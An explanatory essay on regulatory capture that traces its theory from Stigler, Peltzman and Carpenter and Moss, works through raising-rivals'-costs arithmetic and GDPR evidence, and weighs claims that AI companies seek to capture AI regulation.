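# Regulatory capture: how companies shape the rules that bind them, and how to tell capture from sincere concern

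## What regulatory capture is and what a charge of it must prove

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that departs from the public interest because the regulated industry influenced those who made or enforced the policy. American political scientists and economists developed the idea between the 1950s and the 1970s, mostly by studying railways, trucking and airlines. Writers have since applied it to banks, drug companies, oil drilling and, in the last few years, artificial intelligence.

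Critics accuse frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are examples), of capture whether they lobby for regulation or against it. If a company asks for licences or compulsory safety tests, some critics say it wants rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to obey. If it lobbies to soften or stop a bill, others say it is escaping restraint. Both groups could be right, since one company can want a heavy rule for its rivals and a light one for itself. But because the word can be applied to a company whichever way it lobbies, applying it is not yet evidence of anything. Some history is needed to understand what a person who uses the word is claiming.

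### The public interest theory

Until about 1960, most economists and lawyers explained regulation as a response to market failures. In this account, which scholars call the public interest theory, the public asks for a remedy when a monopolist overcharges, a factory pollutes a river, or a patient cannot tell a doctor from a quack, and the government provides one. The legal scholar Richard Posner (1974) wrote in *Theories of Economic Regulation* that the theory assumes markets work badly when left alone and governments can correct them at almost no cost.

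If the theory were right, governments would mainly regulate concentrated industries, where monopoly threatens, and industries whose activity harms or helps outsiders. By the early 1970s, about fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Governments were fixing prices or restricting entry in trucking, taxis, airlines, stockbroking and ocean shipping, where many firms could have competed. Where monopolies did exist, regulation seemed to do little about them. According to ProMarket (2022), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, the economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland studied the regulation of electric utilities and found no evidence that it lowered prices for consumers. However, Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, interpreted their estimates as showing no effect on prices in 1912 but a reduction of about 10 percent by 1937.

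Defenders of the public interest theory could reply that the agencies meant well but administered badly. Posner answered that the regulated firms had often asked for the rules. Railroads backed the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 because it restrained them from charging different customers different prices, a practice that was breaking up their cartels. American Telephone and Telegraph pressed for state regulation to end competition between telephone companies. Posner did not treat such cases as decisive, since other groups supported the same laws. He also objected that nobody had explained how a public perception of the common good becomes a statute. The theory had no mechanism comparable to the self-interest of buyers and sellers in a market.

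### Captured agencies and organised interests

Political scientists made the first sustained attack. Alan Altshuler recalls that studies from the 1950s maintained that agencies had come under the control of the firms they were supposed to regulate. Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) described the process as a life cycle with four stages. During gestation, reformers fight for a statute, often for years. In youth, the new commission works with zeal but little experience, while the public that demanded it turns to other matters. In maturity, it settles into routine and tries to stay on good terms with the industry. In old age, it protects the industry's existing arrangements, usually until a scandal starts the cycle again.

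Bernstein and others relied on a letter of 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer soon to become attorney general, advised a railroad president about the young Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it", because it would adopt the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture ever since. In their edited collection *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

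Posner thought the life cycle was hardly a theory. He objected that it did not explain why an industry strong enough to take over an agency would be too weak to prevent its creation, or why customers could not capture the agency instead. The Interstate Commerce Commission regulated railroads, truckers and barge lines, whose interests clashed, and the life cycle gave no way to predict which of them would win. The Commission's history also ran in the opposite order to the life cycle, since the original act had helped the railroads' cartels and later amendments mostly treated the railroads worse.

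Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains part of how capture happens. A favourable rule benefits everyone in a group, including members who paid nothing toward winning it, so each member has a reason to let the others pay. Economists call this the free-rider problem. In a large group with small stakes, one person's contribution makes no visible difference and costs more than it returns, so the group stays unorganised. In a small group with large stakes, a single member may gain enough to justify paying for the whole campaign, and everyone can see who is shirking. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, put the public cost of American quotas on imported oil at $5 billion a year or more, about $25 for each of some 200 million Americans. Few people will study oil policy to save $25, but a refiner will because it has much more at stake.

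The number of firms in an industry does not by itself determine its political influence, though. Posner pointed out that 10,000 firms giving $1 each raise as much as 10 firms giving $1,000 each. Farmers, barbers and truckers are numerous and have benefited from government policy, partly because larger groups have more votes.

### Stigler's theory and his evidence

Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. In his account, the industry gives a political party votes and resources such as campaign money, fund-raising or jobs for party workers. In return, the party supplies the state's power to coerce, which no private firm has.

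Stigler listed four favours that an industry might seek. One is a direct subsidy. Domestic airlines had collected $1.5 billion in air-mail payments through 1968, even for flights without mail. Another is control over the entry of rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that licensed airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since the board's creation in 1938. An industry may also want power over substitutes and complements, as butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Lastly, it may want the state to fix prices, because firms that have shut out newcomers can still undercut one another.

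He estimated that the refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash as with quotas that cost consumers $5 billion. But he expected industries to prefer control of entry to cash, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share of it. Economists use the term "rent" for the gain that a restriction protects, meaning income above what a competitive market would pay. When a rule gives established firms lasting protection from competitors, people now call that protection a regulatory moat.

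An industry never gets everything it wants from regulation. Small firms have votes, so they do better under regulation than their market share would suggest. The smallest oil refiners, for example, received import quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil consumption, and the percentage fell as refineries grew larger. Regulation also brings hearings and delays, which cost money, and it gives outsiders a say. Railroads had to fight outsiders for permission to close lines that lost money.

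Stigler's first evidence came from trucking. By the early 1930s every American state limited the dimensions and weight of trucks, which had begun to take freight from the railroads. He found looser limits in states where farmers had more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (trucks competed mainly on short hauls, so the railroads had less to fear) and where the highways were better. All three effects were statistically significant. The highway result fits the public interest theory just as well, because heavy trucks break up poor roads. The limits in Texas and Louisiana are more telling. Both states allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks serving one railroad station but only 7,000 pounds on trucks serving two or more, which competed with the railroad, even though a truck does a road the same damage in either case.

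Stigler's study of occupational licensing was weaker. He compared the years in which states first licensed various occupations, and expected early licences where an occupation was large and where its members clustered in cities and could organise easily. More than half of the coefficients were not significant, though all those that were had the sign he expected. When he pooled the occupations, urban concentration mattered but size did not. He also compared occupations with one another and found that licensed workers earned more and worked less often for businesses, which would have had reason to resist licensing, but he claimed only "a modicum of additional support" from that comparison. A later critique in ProMarket calls his analysis crude and two brief case studies a poor basis for conclusions about regulation in general. That criticism is fair, and it matters whenever someone cites Stigler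 as having proved that industries write their own rules.

### Peltzman's vote-seeking regulator

Sam Peltzman, also at Chicago, put the theory into mathematics and changed its conclusion in the process. His regulator wants the largest possible political majority, M. Support depends on the price of the product, p, and on the industry's profit, π:

M = M(p, π), where ∂M/∂p < 0 and ∂M/∂π > 0.

A higher price loses consumers' support, and a higher profit wins producers' support. The regulator cannot choose the two separately. Up to the monopoly price, raising the price raises profit, though by less and less. The regulator's best price satisfies

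−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (∂π/∂p).

The left side is the support the regulator loses by raising the price a dollar, and the right side is the support it gains from the extra profit. At the monopoly price, ∂π/∂p is zero, so the last dollar of price adds nothing to profit but still annoys consumers, and the regulator keeps the price below that level. At the competitive price, the first increases add a good deal to profit. The regulator raises the price as long as it gains more support from producers than it loses from consumers, so the price settles somewhere between the two levels.

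In a made-up example, customers buy 100 − p units at a price of p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. Competition would push the price to $20, and a monopolist would charge $60. Raising the price by a dollar loses the regulator as much support among consumers as $40 of extra industry profit gains it from the industry. At a price of $20, an extra dollar adds about $80 to profit, so the regulator allows the increase. At $40, an extra dollar adds only about $40, so the regulator stops there. The industry earns $1,200, compared with $1,600 for an unrestrained monopolist. If consumers withdrew twice as much support for each price rise, the price would stay at $20.

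In Peltzman's model, then, the regulator serves producers alone only if consumers put up no opposition. Peltzman acknowledged that the model by itself does not determine how close the regulated price is to the competitive price or the monopoly price. Healthy profits in a regulated industry are not enough to show capture, because when costs fall or demand grows, the regulator in his model has reason to allow both higher profits and lower prices.

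### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that resistance from the people who pay for a rule depends on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few or spread over many.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| Costs fall on a few | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, like railroads and truckers | Entrepreneurial politics: a campaigner or official has to rouse the public against an organised industry, as over car safety in the 1960s |
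| Costs spread over many | Client politics: the winners organise and the losers hardly notice, as with many occupational licences | Majoritarian politics: no small group has much at stake, as with a general pension scheme |

Stigler's best examples come from client politics, but most of the environmental, health and safety rules that multiplied around 1970 don't fit that pattern, because they impose heavy costs on particular industries to benefit the general public. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) quotes Peltzman's later concession that the capture theory fits trucking and licensing but has trouble explaining these newer rules. Industry can influence them too, because once the campaign for a rule ends and the public loses interest, the industry still has its costs and its reasons to seek weak enforcement.

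The classification applies to individual rules rather than whole industries. For example, an AI licence that only the largest developers could afford would fall under client politics, but a safety duty that bound only those developers would fall under entrepreneurial politics, and they would probably resist it.

### The problem of deregulation

Within a few years of Peltzman's paper, deregulation cast doubt on the theory. Congress lifted controls on airline prices and entry in 1978, and loosened those on trucking in 1980, over the opposition of most large airlines, the trucking companies and the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. If industries acquire regulation and benefit from it, it is hard to explain how they lost it. Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), attributed much of the change to ideas. According to Wallach's retelling of their account in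 *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, academic criticism of captured agencies persuaded the agencies' own leaders, Congress followed, and the industries gave way with surprising passivity.

Peltzman's *The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (1989) tests the theory against these events. He argued that politicians and firms will abandon a rule once it no longer yields enough gain to share, so deregulation should have come where the gains had disappeared. Martin Neil Baily's *Summary of the Papers* (1989) reviews his findings by industry. Railroads fit the theory because competition from trucks had reduced their gains until regulation lost them money, and in the 1970s they supported deregulation and got it. Peltzman thought airlines fit too. Until the late 1960s, regulation was worth about 10 percent of revenue to the companies and their employees. But airlines that could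 not compete on price competed on service, with more flights and emptier planes. The average share of seats filled fell from 63 percent in the 1950s to 48 percent in the early 1970s, and the gains disappeared.

Trucking does not fit, because unionised truck workers earned a wage premium of more than 30 percent that was still growing when deregulation came. Long-distance telephony fits the public interest theory better, since microwave transmission had removed the natural monopoly that justified the rules.

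The economists Roger Noll and Michael Levine, who discussed the paper at its presentation, disputed the airline case as well. They thought the payoff to airline regulation was rising when it ended. If they are right, neither of the two best-known cases supports the theory. The theory still describes pressures on government if Peltzman is right, but with at least one large exception. Either way, nobody can infer capture just because an industry wants a rule and is able to organise.

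### Rival definitions

Stigler's formula depends on who acquired a regulation and who benefits from it. He dismissed the complaint that such regulation was improper, and thought that blaming the Interstate Commerce Commission for favouring railroads was like blaming a grocery chain for selling groceries. In *Regulatory Capture: A Review* (2006), the economist Ernesto Dal Bó defined capture broadly as the process by which special interests affect state intervention of any kind, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that should control them. For Carpenter and Moss, capture requires regulation to move "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and toward the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

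A hypothetical case shows how these definitions differ. A large drug company lobbies the legislature for compulsory clinical trials, and the resulting law saves many lives but also keeps out small competitors who cannot pay for trials. Stigler would say that the company had acquired a regulation. The case also counts as capture in Dal Bó's broad sense, but not in his narrow one, because no monopoly has manipulated an agency. Carpenter and Moss would call it capture only if the law is worse for the public than the rule the public should have had. Only they ask whether the public lost, which is the question that matters for someone deciding whether to support a rule.

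Their word "intent" can be read in two ways. In explaining it, they require that the industry push regulation away from the public interest "actively and knowingly". Read strictly, this clears a company that sincerely believes its favoured rule is good for everyone, however mistaken the belief and however hard the company lobbied. But when they list what an accuser must show, they ask only for action and intent in pursuit of the policy change. This looser reading seems better, because a company can make a rule worse in good faith and the harm to the public is the same. Its sincerity affects how much blame it deserves and how far to trust its next proposal.

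### Degrees and directions of capture

Carpenter and Moss also distinguished weak from strong capture, breaking with the habit of sorting agencies into captured and uncaptured. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of a regulation but leaves the public better off than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new policy and agency. Suppose a well-designed rule would be worth $100 million a year to the public after costs. If industry influence cuts that to $60 million, the capture is weak, and scrapping the rule would be a mistake. If industry influence turns the benefit into a $20 million loss, the capture is strong. The distinction depends on results, not motives, so an official who cared only about the industry could still produce a weakly captured rule.

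Capture can also be classified by whether it strengthens or weakens regulation. Protective capture adds or tightens rules to shield established firms from entrants. Stigler mostly had this kind in mind, and Carpenter and Moss call it entry-barrier capture. Corrosive capture weakens, delays or blocks rules that would serve the public. One plausible case Carpenter and Moss mention is that of two federal banking agencies which ruled, in the 1990s and early 2000s, that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. They think much of the recent debate about capture concerns the corrosive kind, which firms might find easier to organise because lower costs benefit a whole industry, whereas a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

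The remedy depends on whether capture has produced rules that protect incumbents or weakened rules that protect the public. Repeal may fix a strongly captured rule of the first kind, but corrosive capture calls for a sounder rule, because repeal would weaken regulation further. If an industry has blocked a rule altogether, there is no captured regulation to compare with having none, so the degree of capture has to be measured by the benefit the public never received.

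Critics accuse AI companies of both kinds of capture. Those who say a company wants rules that shield it from competitors are alleging protective capture, and have to argue that the public would be better off with a lighter or different rule. Those who say a company is dodging restraint are alleging corrosive capture, and have to argue for a heavier rule. The two groups disagree largely about how dangerous the technology is and what rule it needs, and facts about the company's lobbying can't settle those questions.

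### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest is, show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry sought this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An accuser must first give an account of the public interest, because the rest of the charge depends on it. Engstrom (2013) likewise argues that an accuser is always comparing the actual policy with one that never existed. Carpenter and Moss let the accuser choose the measure, which may be the calculations of welfare economics or the repeated choices of democratic majorities, provided that others could show the account to be wrong. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests the statutes that Congress has passed as one possible measure. That works when an agency ignores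 its mandate, but it helps little when the industry may have shaped the statute, as in Stigler's trucking and licensing cases, or when the legislature is still writing it.

A charge of capture needs evidence that policy shifted away from what the public wanted, separate from evidence of bad behaviour. Some officials at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, took bribes and gifts from the industry. Yet according to Wallach's summary of his chapter in the Carpenter and Moss volume, Christopher Carrigan found a broad public consensus behind the agency's preference for energy production over caution. The misconduct was real, but it is much less clear whether it caused such a shift.

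Proving that industry influence caused a policy is harder still. Carpenter (2013) points out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* that policy may match an industry's wishes because officials are representing voters, or because the industry and the public want the same thing. Mine safety enforcement in the United States, for example, has tended to soften under Republican administrations, which Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer, in the same volume, attribute to elections that produced a government friendlier to business. Historical sources can also undercut a charge of capture. The economist Thomas Hazlett had presented the Federal Radio Commission's refusal to widen the broadcast band in 1927 as a favor to established broadcasters. Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the sources and found that engineers, radio manufacturers and amateurs opposed the expansion, while broadcasters were divided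 and some were among its strongest supporters.

Wallach calls this definition "exceptionally demanding", and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may lead them to miss real cases. They come closest to a full demonstration with the Civil Aeronautics Board, but even there they find the industry's causal role hard to prove. They also recognise that citizens and officials have to decide on inconclusive evidence. A missing step in the proof should lower an observer's confidence in the charge, and it shows what evidence to look for next.

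Several familiar accusations of capture leave out a step. Showing that a company would profit from a rule establishes only a motive. Stigler encouraged people to infer a rule's purpose from who benefits, but Noll pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners nearly always succeeds. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and he presumed that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or broad public support could also explain the firms' silence.

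Evidence that a company lobbied and got what it wanted shows action and perhaps influence, but it doesn't show whether the result served the public interest. The firm may simply have had the better argument. Reiss (2014) warns that the label "capture" can stigmatise useful contact between regulators and firms, which often hold information that nobody else has. Evidence that an official went to work for the industry shows even less, since a job offer proves neither that a decision was bad nor that the official made it in return for the job. After financial crises and oil spills, people often conclude that the industry must have captured the regulator because the regulator failed, but that conclusion also requires evidence of what the industry did.

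Companies' defenders also rely on weak arguments. A firm's claim that its proposal is good for the public counts for little, because participants in regulatory proceedings typically describe their own interests that way, as Owen observes in *What Makes Reform Happen*. A company's request for regulation does not clear it of the charge either, since protective capture begins with such a request. But if no government has yet adopted the rule, policy has not shifted, and a critic can allege at most an attempt at capture.

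## Working out who gains from a rule: compliance costs and barriers to entry

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on testing, audits and record-keeping. Economists call this a fixed cost because it stays the same however much a company sells. It would be 0.2 percent of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 50 percent for one earning $40 million. The smaller company would probably close, and others like it would never start.

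The large company has lost $20 million too. It comes out ahead only if the smaller company's customers, or those the smaller company would have won later, are worth more than that. If the two companies sell to different people, the rule is just an expense for both. Critics of AI regulation often look only at who carries the heavier burden, but to show that a company would profit from a rule, they also have to estimate what it gains from weaker competition.

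### How rules keep competitors out

A licence can exclude newcomers even when the fee is small, because it makes them wait. An entrant with a payroll of $5 million a month that waits a year for permission spends $60 million before its first sale, while licensed companies keep selling. An agency can also stop issuing licences, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with trunk airlines.

Lawmakers often exempt existing firms from new rules, since it seems unfair to make them rebuild what was legal when they built it. The American Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission limits for new industrial plants but left most existing plants to the states. A company that built a new plant might then have to pay for equipment that older competitors did without. An AI law that required approval for new models but not for those already on sale would have a similar effect, though it would fade quickly in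 an industry whose products go out of date within a year or so.

A technical standard can favour one firm if its writers copy that firm's practice. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes how London's weavers obtained protection through a clause in Magna Carta that set one standard for all cloth woven in the kingdom. A company whose methods become the standard has nothing to change, while a competitor with a different method has to abandon it, even if it works just as well.

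Lawmakers can spare small firms by setting a threshold below which a rule does not apply. AI bills have based thresholds on the computation used to train a model, the money spent on training, and the developer's revenue. A fixed limit on computation covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects the cost of any given capability to fall to about a tenth within roughly a year, and warns that a limit set at today's frontier will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply. A limit on training spending can instead exempt increasingly capable models, because a model as capable as last year's best may now cost too little to reach the limit.

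Ball would regulate companies instead of models. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI startups, prefers a revenue threshold. Its *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* points out that small teams build costly models, so a threshold based on training cost may not separate small developers from large ones. But a revenue threshold would not cover a well-funded laboratory that trains powerful models and sells very little.

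### Raising rivals' costs

A firm that sells below cost to drive out a competitor loses money now for uncertain profits later. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) described a cheaper method. If a firm can raise its competitors' costs, they cut output and it can raise its price or market share immediately, even if none of them closes. Salop and Scheffman wrote that a compulsory product standard may exclude rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing. They also cited Oliver Williamson's analysis of an industry-wide wage agreement, which had raised costs more for small firms that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machinery.

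Their model has one dominant firm surrounded by many small ones, but a market with two firms is easier to follow. In the model named after the French mathematician Augustin Cournot, each firm decides how much to produce, given what the other produces, and the price falls as total output rises. Let the price be 100 minus total output. If the leader produces q₁ at a unit cost of c₁, and the rival produces q₂ at a unit cost of c₂, the leader's profit is

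(100 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁) × q₁.

Whatever the rival produces, the leader does best with q₁ = (100 − q₂ − c₁)/2. The rival's best output follows the same formula with the two firms swapped, and solving both together gives

q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂)/3.

At that output, the price exceeds the leader's unit cost by q₁, so the leader's profit is q₁ squared. The table gives the results for unit costs of 20 each and for three possible rules.

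| Rule | Leader's unit cost | Rival's unit cost | Price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 20 | 20 | 46.7 | 711 | 711 |
| Adds 2 to the leader's cost and 10 to the rival's | 22 | 30 | 50.7 | 822 | 427 |
| Adds 2 to the leader's cost and exempts the rival | 22 | 20 | 47.3 | 642 | 747 |
| Adds 2 to the leader's cost and 4 to the rival's | 22 | 24 | 48.7 | 711 | 608 |

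The leader should lobby for a rule that adds 2 to its unit cost and 10 to its rival's, but against the same rule if the rival is exempt. If a rule adds a to the leader's unit cost and b to the rival's, the leader's output changes by (b − 2a)/3. Its profit rises only if the rival's unit cost goes up by more than twice as much as its own (b > 2a). The last row is the break-even case, b = 2a.

The factor of two comes from the rival's reaction. If the leader kept its output unchanged, the rival would cut its own by b/2 and the price would rise by b/2. The leader gains only if that rise exceeds its extra cost of a. Salop and Scheffman use essentially the same test, in which the leader gains if the price at which it can sell its original output rises by more than its average cost. In their model, the price rise depends on the buyers. If buyers have no alternative, the price rises by nearly as much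 as the small firms' costs, so a leader can profit from a rule that raises its own costs almost as much as theirs. If buyers would leave rather than pay more, the leader gains nothing.

A company can also favour a rule without wanting to put anyone at a disadvantage. Suppose the leader voluntarily takes a precaution that costs 2 per unit, and the rival does not. The leader earns 642, as in the third row. A law that makes the rival take the same precaution at the same cost raises the leader's profit to 676, and the two firms compete on equal terms. Executives who say they want a level playing field are describing this case. An outsider can check the claim by finding out whether the company really takes the precaution and whether competitors could match it at a similar cost.

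The number of firms also matters. In a market with four large firms and one small one, a rule that costs the large firms 2 per unit and the small one 10 still benefits each large firm, because 10 is more than twice 2. But each gains only 28, compared with 111 when there were two firms. The four share what the small firm loses, so each is tempted to free-ride on the others' lobbying, as Olson would predict. A leader with several strong competitors therefore gains little from a rule that hurts only startups, unless it expects one of them to become a serious threat.

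Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, note that the traditional theory dealt with costs that vary with output. A fixed cost, like the $20 million a year for testing, helps the leader only by driving a competitor out or keeping one from starting. Suppose the rival in the two-firm market already has overheads of 600, which reduce its profit from 711 to 111. A rule that costs each firm 150 doesn't change how much either wants to produce, so as long as both stay, the price remains at 46.7 and the leader is 150 poorer. But the rival is now losing 39. If it closes, the leader can charge 60 and earn 1,450 after paying for the rule, roughly double its earlier profit. A company that supports a costly rule to limit competition is therefore betting that a competitor will leave or stay away, and it loses money if none does.

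These examples assume that the two firms sell identical products, nobody new enters, no foreign competitor escapes the rule, and demand doesn't change. But a safety rule might bring in customers who would not otherwise trust the product, and Salop and Scheffman recognise that buyers can then be better off even at a higher price. The largest omission is the rule's safety benefit. The table doesn't count the accidents the rule would prevent, so it can show who would profit from the rule but not whether the public should want it.

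### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

Economists can use the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, to measure these effects. It restricts what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, audience measurement, hosting and social media tools. Between May and December 2018, they used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times, as if from France, and record each site's vendors. One week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites tended to keep the big vendors, and market concentration rose by 17 percent. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase.

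By the end of the year both changes had disappeared in the market as a whole. They lasted only in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, where concentration had risen by 25 percent in the first week and was still 6 percent above its old level in December. The researchers could only compare before with after, because websites outside Europe also had to change how they treated European visitors and so could not serve as a control group. They trust the first-week figures most, because the use of vendors was growing anyway and later figures mix that growth with the effect of the law. The rebound is also hard to interpret because regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have concluded that they could relax.

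Google and Facebook may have gained here because of how websites chose their suppliers, rather than because of paperwork costs. When the websites cut their lists, they kept the best-known suppliers, perhaps because those offered a better product or looked safer legally. If hospitals or banks become liable for the AI systems they buy, they may also prefer a well-known supplier, even if the law adds no costs for small ones.

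The best-known estimate of the law's effect on new products is more dramatic but less certain. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect and that the number of new apps fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. The economists used a model of demand and entry to calculate that users would lose about 32 percent of the value they got from apps in the long run, not counting whatever greater privacy is worth to them.

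Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had been clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at the time. More than 116,000 apps vanished in a single day well before the law took effect, and Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, saw no comparable drop. This objection seriously weakens the claim about apps that disappeared. It weakens the claim about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues also found that the number of new apps fell by about half in Apple's store. The decline in new apps began in 2017 in both stores. The economists take this as a sign that developers anticipated the law, but a maturing market could explain some of it.

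The economists also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey relied on developers' own explanations and included only those still in business, but it shows that the law kept some products off the market.

A recent review, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), describes the average cost of the GDPR as modest, citing a 2.1 percent fall in technology companies' profits and a 0.1 to 0.6 percent increase in production costs. It describes the uneven burden as the more reliable finding, with small firms burdened most and large ones benefiting from the concentration, and recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies. That reading seems fair, but the study of web vendors supports a lasting gain for large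 firms only in advertising. None of this research is evidence of capture, because it doesn't show that Google or Facebook wanted the law.

### What AI rules are likely to cost

Most of the available figures on the cost of complying with AI rules are forecasts, and they differ greatly. Two widely cited estimates put the cost of bringing a system into compliance with the EU's AI Act at up to €400,000 and up to 17 percent of its development cost. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeat both. The 17 percent figure comes from a 2021 study by Moritz Laurer and colleagues, published three years before the EU adopted the final text, and both figures are upper limits. Still, a cost of €400,000 would be 20 percent of revenue for a startup earning €2 million and 0.004 percent for a company earning €10 billion.

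The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) gives much smaller figures. It puts the cost of documentation and providing information, which are only part of the work, at about €8,000 for a high-risk system, meaning one used for a sensitive purpose such as judging creditworthiness. The Commission proposed extending the simpler paperwork already allowed for small firms to somewhat larger ones, which WiredGov's *EU simplification agenda* describes as companies with up to 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. The Commission expected each of these companies to save about €2,000, which would hardly decide whether a company enters a market. For many of its other proposals, the Commission admitted it had no reliable evidence of compliance costs.

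The same document suggests that uncertainty about a rule can cost more than the paperwork. The Commission had estimated that providers of high-risk systems would together pay at most €200 million to €600 million a year, including verification, if agreed technical standards existed. Without them, it now expects costs to be about 34 percent higher, or €68 million to €204 million more. That percentage averages companies' guesses in a survey where almost half the respondents had more than 750 employees, so it is weak evidence about startups. A company with a large legal department can probably cope better with an unclear rule than a ten-person firm can.

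For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart asked several language models how long a frontier developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act, a New York bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in later years. Rinehart presents this as a burden, but the bill covered models that cost $100 million or more to train. Even at $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to about $560,000, less than 0.6 percent of the cost of training one such model. If these estimates are roughly right, the paperwork would not keep out a company that could afford to train the model. The estimates are for an earlier version of the bill, which the state later changed, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

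Rules that apply to ordinary businesses are more likely to create barriers to entry. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally favours free markets, used language models to estimate the cost of complying with AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, at $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. That would be 2 to 6 percent of revenue every year for a firm with $10 million in annual revenue, but negligible for one with $10 billion. These estimates are uncertain. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* tested the method on California's rules for risk assessments, and two models predicted 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, compared with an official estimate of 120. It is not yet known which was closer.

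Small firms may also lose money because of rules that bind only their suppliers. In a survey by The App Association, a trade group, small technology firms in the EU and the UK put their losses from delayed AI models and product launches at €94,000 to €322,000 a year on average. The group blames regulation for the delays. It has an interest in a high number, and respondents can't easily know what they would have earned without the delays. Still, exempting a startup from a rule doesn't protect it if its supplier holds back a product because of that rule.

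Some of these costs should fall as AI takes over the paperwork. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that this would shrink large firms' advantage, and suggests writing rules that take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Automation would help with reports and record-keeping, but much less with a year's wait for a licence or a test that needs expensive computing time.

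The forecasts are too rough to establish how large a barrier to entry any particular AI rule would create, but they show why its scope matters so much. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies. This seems right for a rule that binds every business using AI, but less convincing for a law such as California's SB 53, which has a category for frontier developers with revenue above $500 million (McGuireWoods, *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements*, 2025). The companies that pay for such a rule are few and well organised, and the startups they might want to keep out of the market are mostly exempt.

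### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's 1983 article takes its title from the American laws that banned Sunday alcohol sales. According to a summary by the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws increased their income. Politicians could quote the Baptists in public while the bootleggers benefited, and a rule with both kinds of supporter was more likely to succeed than a rule with only one.

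In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called this a "perhaps novel but crude theory". People often apply it more crudely than he intended, labeling a company the bootlegger because it would profit from a safety rule and then treating the rule as discredited. The company's profit has no bearing on whether the Baptists, the rule's sincere supporters, are right about the harm. Leading manufacturers came to support rules on tobacco and on ozone-depleting refrigerants, and anyone who opposed those rules for that reason alone would have ignored the evidence on smoking and the ozone layer.

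In the two-firm market, a rule may enrich its sponsor and still be worth having. Under the rule that costs the leader 2 and the rival 10, the leader gains 111, the rival loses 284 and buyers lose 205, so the three together are 379 worse off. If the rule prevents accidents that would have cost other people 500, society gains 121 and should accept it, even though it protects the leader from competition. If it prevents only 200 worth of accidents, society should reject it. The leader gains 111 in both cases, so its gain doesn't show whether society should accept the rule.

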